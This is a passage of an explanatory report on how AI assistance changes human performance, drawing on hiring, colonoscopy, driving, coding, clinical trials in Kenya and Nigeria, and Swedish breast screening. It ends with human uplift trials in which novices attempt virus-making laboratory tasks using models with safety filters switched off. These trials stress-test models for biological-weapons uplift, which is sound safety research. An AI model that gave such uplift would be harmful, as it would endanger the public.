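Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each one had a correct answer. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told which. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice, but not on the other 32.

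Recruiters were more accurate with either imperfect AI than with none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that they were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. These figures contradict the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

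The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did significantly better only on a measure that also took their confidence into account. Collins notes that this result barely reached the usual threshold for significance and doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find it again. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording may have changed how people behaved.

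The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application and followed its advice less often. Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to overrule it and skilled enough to improve on its advice. With the perfect AI, overruling it made them less accurate than inexperienced recruiters.

The experiment supports the claim that people check less when they expect an AI to be reliable. It does not show attention fading over months, because the task took about an hour and the recruiters knew the AI's accuracy from the start. It also gives employers little reason to choose a weaker AI. The better one was right about 85% of the time on its own, so the recruiters lost far more by overruling it when it was right than they could have gained from using the weaker one.

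#### Planting failures

Employers could keep people alert by occasionally inserting a case with a deliberately wrong AI answer, then telling the person supervising the AI whether they caught it. If real errors occur once in 1,000 cases, someone who handles 200 cases a day sees one about every five days. Planting one error in every 50 cases would add four a day. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

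Planted failures would make checking worthwhile without adding real errors, and the manager would learn what share of failures the supervisor catches. But they have to resemble real failures, or people will learn to spot only the planted ones. The manager also needs a reliable way to withdraw them before anyone acts on them. Dell'Acqua's experiment did not test planted failures or the remedies that Dell'Acqua suggests, which are stronger incentives and more engaging tasks.

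### Skill

When a machine takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and lose skill at it. This matters if the machine becomes unavailable, for example after a cyberattack, but also while it is running. In the formula, cases move from "only the person right" to "neither right", so the person has fewer chances to correct the AI, however well they judge when to trust it.

#### Colonoscopy in Poland

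The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 with the new system.

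| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the AI, their adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

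If the fall is real, some trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may have overstated AI's benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. In the later period, AI seemed to add 2.9 points to the doctors' rate. But their unaided rate had already dropped, and their rate with AI was still 3.1 points below their original unaided rate.

The study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which stayed at about six per 100 examinations. That is reassuring for patients, but the estimate is so rough that the true number could have fallen or risen by almost half.

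#### Objections to the Polish study

Nobody randomly assigned the clinics to use AI or not, so something else may have changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its national screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists.

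The patients therefore differed too. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for why patients were examined, because the records of more than a third gave no reason. The falls were also largest at the two clinics where rates had been highest. If those rates had been high partly by luck, they would probably have dropped anyway.

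Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have kept the skill but searched less carefully when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that give this some support. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. In the other, doctors found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. Both results suggest a change of habit, which a clinic might reverse faster than a loss of skill.

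#### Later studies

Newer studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

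| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group performed significantly differently from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but the estimate does not rule out a fall of up to about five points.

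The Norwegian trial might also have missed a loss of skill for other reasons. It did not count polyps under 5 mm, which the Polish study included if they were adenomas. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case they would not have lost practice. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden some harm.

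Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. It describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and, like the Polish doctors, kept using it. In an analysis of 4,712 patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. But the study covered only one hospital, and growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

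Together, these studies make a large, general loss of skill among experienced colonoscopists unlikely. There is even less evidence from other kinds of clinical work. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

#### People who are still learning

The risk may be greater for people who have not yet learned the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. People given an AI did better at first, but when they lost access to it after 10 to 15 minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

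Because participants were randomly assigned, it is clear that the AI caused the difference, but fifteen minutes may be too short for anyone to lose a skill. People may instead become less willing to struggle with a problem after getting quick answers, and the experiments do not show how long that lasts.

How people use an AI seems to affect their later skill more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with an AI and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse afterwards, but later skill was more closely related to how much of the reasoning people had done themselves. Weaker solvers may have both asked for more help and reasoned less, so this result is only suggestive.

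Using AI may weaken some of the skills people need to supervise it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults in it, especially if they used the assistant passively. Programmers need these skills to check code that an AI has written.

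#### Practice without AI

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at one part of a job can be harmless. A doctor who puts less effort into looking for polyps may put more into inspecting hidden parts of the bowel. Losing practice becomes unsafe, they argue, when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

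Separate records would at least show a decline in skill. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether scheduled practice prevents this, and the Polish figures give some reason to doubt that it does. The doctors there did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more than most practice schemes would require. If their skill declined, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Practice might need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, or a deliberate effort to search the whole bowel.

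There is some evidence that a different design helps learners. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites an experiment in which secondary-school students practised maths with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but did not remove it.

### Caution

People may also offset a safety improvement by taking more risk, which researchers call *behavioural adaptation*. Suppose a new feature would halve a driver's chance of crashing if they drove as before. The car feels safer, so the driver begins to drive faster, look at a phone or set out when tired. If these habits double the risk, the driver is as likely to crash as they were without the feature.

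People are more likely to adapt their behavior when they can feel a system protecting them. Drivers can constantly feel a lane-keeping system working. Automatic emergency braking operates only when a crash is imminent, so most drivers rarely notice it and have less reason to change how they drive.

#### Partial automation and emergency braking

A partly automated car steers and keeps its distance from other vehicles while the driver supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied BMW and Nissan cars with such systems and found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents collisions (IIHS, 2024). Its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

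In BMW and Mini cars, emergency braking was associated with a 13% drop in claims for damage to other people's property, according to Edmunds, a car-buying guide. The drop was 25% in cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The drop was almost the same in cars that had lane-centring as well, which makes a car partly automated.

Edmunds also reports that IIHS found larger reductions in crash rates among cars with partial automation, but IIHS concluded that the automation itself added no safety benefit. Cars with more expensive packages may differ in other equipment and in who buys them, so a lower crash rate does not show which feature was responsible.

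Crash data cannot show why partial automation added so little safety. Drivers may have become less careful or attentive, which cancelled out a real benefit. Or the systems may prevent few crashes beyond those that emergency braking already prevents. The data are therefore better evidence that these systems failed to improve safety than that they made drivers reckless. The data also come from older systems, and newer ones may do better.

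Emergency braking has a much stronger record. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reports that it was associated with 49% fewer crashes in which a car hits the one in front. The figure comes from a partnership with carmakers, whose data cover 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). The study counted real crashes, so its result already includes the effect of any extra risks drivers took because they had the system.

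Better technology also led to better results. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports a reduction of 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. The benefit for people outside the car is smaller and less certain. MITRE reports 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, while Harkey puts the reduction for pedestrians at 30% in Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024).

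Emergency braking avoids most of the problems of supervision. The driver keeps driving and so stays attentive and in practice, and the system brakes only when the driver has not reacted in time. If it fails to brake, the driver is usually no worse off than in a car without it. In a partly automated car, by contrast, the machine does the routine driving and the person has to catch its failures.

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with cameras that track their eyes, sensors that detect their hands, and alerts when they look away. In 2024, IIHS rated these safeguards "poor" in 11 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal. The ratings measure the quality of the safeguards, not their effect on crashes. Researchers would need to compare similar cars with and without driver monitoring to measure that effect, which the BMW and Nissan studies did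 not do.

#### Confidence in AI-written code

Programmers who use AI assistants can lose caution and become too confident in their code. In "Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?" (2022), Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

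A second experiment, "Lost at C" (2023), found much less harm. Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in the C language. The rate of serious security bugs was at most 10% higher among students with an AI assistant than among those without one. The tasks may explain the difference. Perry and colleagues chose problems such as encryption, where code can work and still be unsafe, while many mistakes in a C program cause visible failures.

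Both experiments used early code models, so the bug rates they found are a poor guide to those of current assistants. The finding about confidence may hold for longer, because working code gives a programmer little sign of a hidden weakness, whoever wrote it. Better models could even increase programmers' confidence by making fewer visible mistakes.

In the study by Perry and colleagues, participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests wrote safer code. They may simply have been better programmers, so the result does not show that a warning would help others. An automatic security scan, which neither experiment tested, would be closer to emergency braking because it can catch a weakness the programmer never suspected.

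## When better decisions do not reduce measured harm

A team can make better decisions with an AI without reducing the number of people who come to harm. Researchers therefore distinguish *process measures* of how well people did the work, such as the quality of a treatment plan, from *outcome measures* of what happened to patients, such as deaths and failed treatments.

### From advice to outcome

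Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an AI tool flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started him on medication.

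Good advice could help the boy only if Njeri acted on it, a specialist was available, and treatment changed what would otherwise have happened to him. Much of an AI's benefit can be lost at any of these steps.

Clinicians often set advice aside because they trust their own judgement or lack time. Even if they act on it, the next stage of care may be no quicker. In LungIMPACT, an English trial covering 93,326 chest X-rays, an AI picked out abnormal X-rays for radiologists to read first. According to UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the trial, radiologists reported sooner, but patients did not get a lung cancer diagnosis significantly sooner. The trial left the rest of the pathway unchanged, and a patient with a suspicious X-ray usually needs further scans and a biopsy. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*,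 advise against using AI to reorder X-ray queues in this setting.

Finally, even a large improvement in a doctor's reasoning may change few outcomes when treatment makes little difference. Many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

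The benefit of correct AI advice can shrink at each step between the advice and the patient's outcome. Suppose that treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and that better decisions could have prevented 10 of those failures. If the AI gives the right advice in 8 of those 10 cases, clinicians act on it in 4 of the 8, and the necessary drug or referral is available in 3 of the 4, failures fall from 20 to 17. That is a 15% reduction, even though the AI was right in 80% of the preventable cases.

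### Fewer errors in the notes

Njeri's tool is called AI Consult. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o for its clinical officers. These officers have about three years of training and usually see patients without a doctor. The tool checks the patient's record as the officer fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a critical one. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to follow it.

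*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians had AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%.

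Clinicians did not reliably act on the alerts until Penda coached them. In the first month, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently. During that month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had repeatedly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

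Penda then showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues and asked them to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them after the patient left to collect medicine, so warnings about the prescription came too late. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

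Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those it reached, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data.

The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 4% of the patients reached by phone eight days later still felt unwell. Most of the errors therefore either did no harm or did harm that the call could not detect. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of harm. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

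The error rates are uncertain. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained a treatment error. OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis, also had its GPT-4.1 model rate the notes. Treatment errors fell by 22% according to the model's ratings, compared with 13% according to the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians wrote their notes with feedback from one language model and another graded them.

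### The randomised trial

The next study made patient outcomes its main result. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and research assistants phoned them after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient's clinician was in.

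A panel of family physicians then decided which patients' treatment had failed. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of a result with AI Consult divided by the odds without it. A ratio above 1 is good for the quality ratings and bad for failures, hospitalisations and deaths.

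| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better rating for diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for completeness of notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

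The notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were clearly better with AI Consult, but treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups. Some specific process measures did not improve either, including correct use of antibiotics for fever and new diagnoses of high blood pressure. The fever comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

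#### Good alerts, incomplete responses

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, either definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%). It considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel found 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

Clinicians rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had partly or fully followed it. A hospital that counted only ignored alerts would miss most of these responses.

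However, better responses would not always have helped the patient. For example, Penda had set the tool to give a red alert when vital signs were missing. Recording vital signs improves the note and occasionally reveals a serious illness, but it changes nothing for most patients with a cold.

#### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult than without it (2.2% against 2.0%, a raw odds ratio of 1.08). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The University of Birmingham's statement gives the raw percentages, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

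The likely explanation is that the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI group, that group would look worse even if the tool helped at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

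| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Failures are less common with the AI at each clinic but more common overall, because most of the AI group went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

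Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. Adjusting for officers may have changed the result, because it limits the influence of any one officer with many patients and many failures. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it depends on a statistical model and has a wide margin of error.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. This is weaker support than it sounds, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

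#### What the trial could have detected

A trial's *power* is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With n patients in each group and failure rates of p₁ and p₂, the smallest difference a trial can detect with 80% power is roughly:

p₁ − p₂ = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 4,650 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2.0% without the tool, the rate with the tool would have to be just under 1.3%, so the tool would have to prevent more than a third of treatment failures.

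This is still too optimistic, because patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar results. Ninety patients of one officer provide less information than ninety patients who each saw a different officer. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this clustering by planning for 1.5 times as many patients as they would otherwise have needed. In effect, each group counted as about 3,100 patients, and the failure rate would have to fall to about 1.1%.

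The next table gives the trial's approximate power for several possible effects.

| True failure rate with AI Consult (2.0% without) | Power, ignoring clustering | Power, allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 98% | 90% |
| 1.3% | 76% | 58% |
| 1.55% (the trial's adjusted estimate) | 38% | 27% |
| 1.8% | 10% | 8% |

If AI Consult really lowers the odds of failure by 23%, a trial of this size would miss the effect about three times in four. Detecting it with 80% power would have required about 40,000 patients. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. The paper attributes its limited precision partly to fewer failures than expected, but the comparison group's 2.0% rate matched the plan's assumption.

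The trial neither showed an effect nor ruled one out. Its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues' estimate comes to about 500 fewer failures per 100,000 patients, with a range from 1,300 fewer to 100 more. It is therefore unlikely that the model halves failures or greatly increases them. If the true figure is 500, the model would cost about $8 for each failure prevented, which would be very good value.

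Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that AI Consult had caused serious harm, but there were only 31 hospitalisations and deaths among the patients they analysed, too few to rule out a rare danger. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Follow-up also ended after 14 days, too early to show most of the benefit of, for example, treating high blood pressure.

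### Better notes or better care

In both Kenyan studies, reviewers judged the quality of care from notes that clinicians wrote with the AI's help. Reviewers cannot see what a clinician failed to notice or record, so a more complete note may make the care look better than it was.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and could revise it after reading a language model's comments. A clinic physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which one the model had influenced.

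The health workers said the tool had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who reviewed the notes of 59 patients found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. But the physicians who had met those patients found errors in 93% of the original plans and 90% of the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the larger group of 450 patients with usable ratings, these physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones.

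The model's comments led health workers to avoid 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. But they also led to 42 extra tests for anaemia and urinary infections, only two of which were positive. Overall, patients were no more likely to get the right treatment for any of the three conditions.

One reason was that health workers could barely tell good advice from bad. They followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. This corresponds roughly to an s + k of 1.04 in the formula for team accuracy, where 1 means no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

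The academic physicians may have been right where they disagreed with the clinic's physicians. They had more training and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure, which usually does its damage years later. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients partly because the first physician had rated their plans as especially harmful, so these patients were not typical. The tool was also different from AI Consult, and the people using it had less training than the physicians who treated the patients. The study shows that reviews of notes can exaggerate a benefit, but it does not show that they did so in Kenya.

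### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening had a more favourable result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* gives the trial's final results, including details of interval cancers, meaning cancers that doctors diagnosed within about two years of a clear screening.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
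|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit of the interval was an 18% increase, so AI support met this criterion.

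AI Consult's confidence interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, looks no worse. The tool would have met the same standard if its researchers had set it in advance. They didn't, and choosing a standard after seeing the results makes it too easy to declare success. Still, the two trials' main results are more alike than the summaries "AI improves screening" and "AI does not improve outcomes" suggest.

The Swedish trial had eleven times as many participants as the Kenyan trial, but its result was not much more precise because precision depends mainly on the number of events. Group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 175 interval cancers in the Swedish trial, compared with 196 treatment failures in the Kenyan trial.

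In MASAI, too, AI increased detection more than it reduced interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. A Barcelona radiologist notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial did not measure long-term outcomes. It also covered only one country and one AI system.

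#### What the AI did in each trial

The AI's role helps explain why the results had such different practical value.

| | What the AI did | What people still had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Commented on decisions about almost any illness | Change the plan, often for patients who would recover anyway | Better notes and plans, no clear change in treatment failure |
| LungIMPACT | Moved abnormal X-rays up the queue | Arrange the same further tests as before | Faster reports, no significantly faster diagnosis |
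| MASAI | Chose which scans got a second reader and helped radiologists find cancers | Read the scan and follow up suspicious findings | 44% less reading, no sign of extra missed cancers |

In the MASAI trial, the AI chose whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and its choice took effect automatically. Radiologists could still overlook or dismiss a cancer, but the AI saved reading time either way. Women with suspicious scans entered an established screening programme, and breast cancer rarely clears up by itself.

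The standard for success was also lower, because saving work was a benefit in itself. AI Consult was added to ordinary care and saved no time, with a median consultation of 11 minutes in both groups, so the argument for using it depends much more on better outcomes. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI might do more good by drafting notes so that health workers have time to see more patients. A trial of that use could count the additional patients who received care and check that treatment failed no more often.

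## Human trials in AI safety testing

Some AI safety trials measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. A developer who worries that someone will use a model to make a weapon hopes to find no uplift, whereas in the Kenyan clinics it was disappointing that the tool made no clear difference to patients. Human trials also matter for oversight, where people check AI work that they could not judge without help.

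### From expert questions to uplift

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Like a model's score on a medical exam, this result is weak evidence of what an untrained user could do with the model. A malicious beginner would have to work out what to ask, recognise wrong answers and carry out the right ones by hand. But a test that allows one answer per question could understate the danger, because a user can spend hours asking several models and comparing their replies.

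Low scores once reassured developers, since a model that knew less than an expert probably could not replace one. That reassurance ended when models began to outscore experts. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can no longer learn much from many benchmark tasks, although the hardest ones still separate newer models from older ones.

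Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that developers should test real people using AI and compare them with people who have only the internet. In its own early trials, participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, and some could use Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no other human uplift trials by the seven leading developers it covers.

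Two more ambitious studies appeared in February 2026, and their headline results seem to contradict each other.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Both groups could search the internet. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

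Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together represented parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a success rate far lower with AI than without it, and also with one more than two and a half times as high.

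The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside experts and skilled forecasters also predicted much higher rates than participants achieved. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two-thirds of the time.

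AI may have helped with one task, growing cells in the laboratory. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference on the same test (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

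Even a real improvement in growing cells would barely have changed the main result. If AI had raised the success rate on that task by a quarter and changed nothing else, about six people in the AI group would have completed all three tasks instead of five.

Hong and colleagues also tracked partial progress through 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests modest uplift and makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these participants and models.

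### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do without entering a laboratory. Participants answered difficult biology questions or solved longer problems that involved programming, all taken from eight benchmarks. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between AI and ordinary internet search. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, attempted the longer problems, and the researchers randomly assigned each to work with or without AI. The results for two of the benchmarks therefore come from the larger group, and the results for the other six come from the same ten people.

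Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. On the eighth benchmark, a virology problem, people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that problem, so an AI had less to add.

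On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

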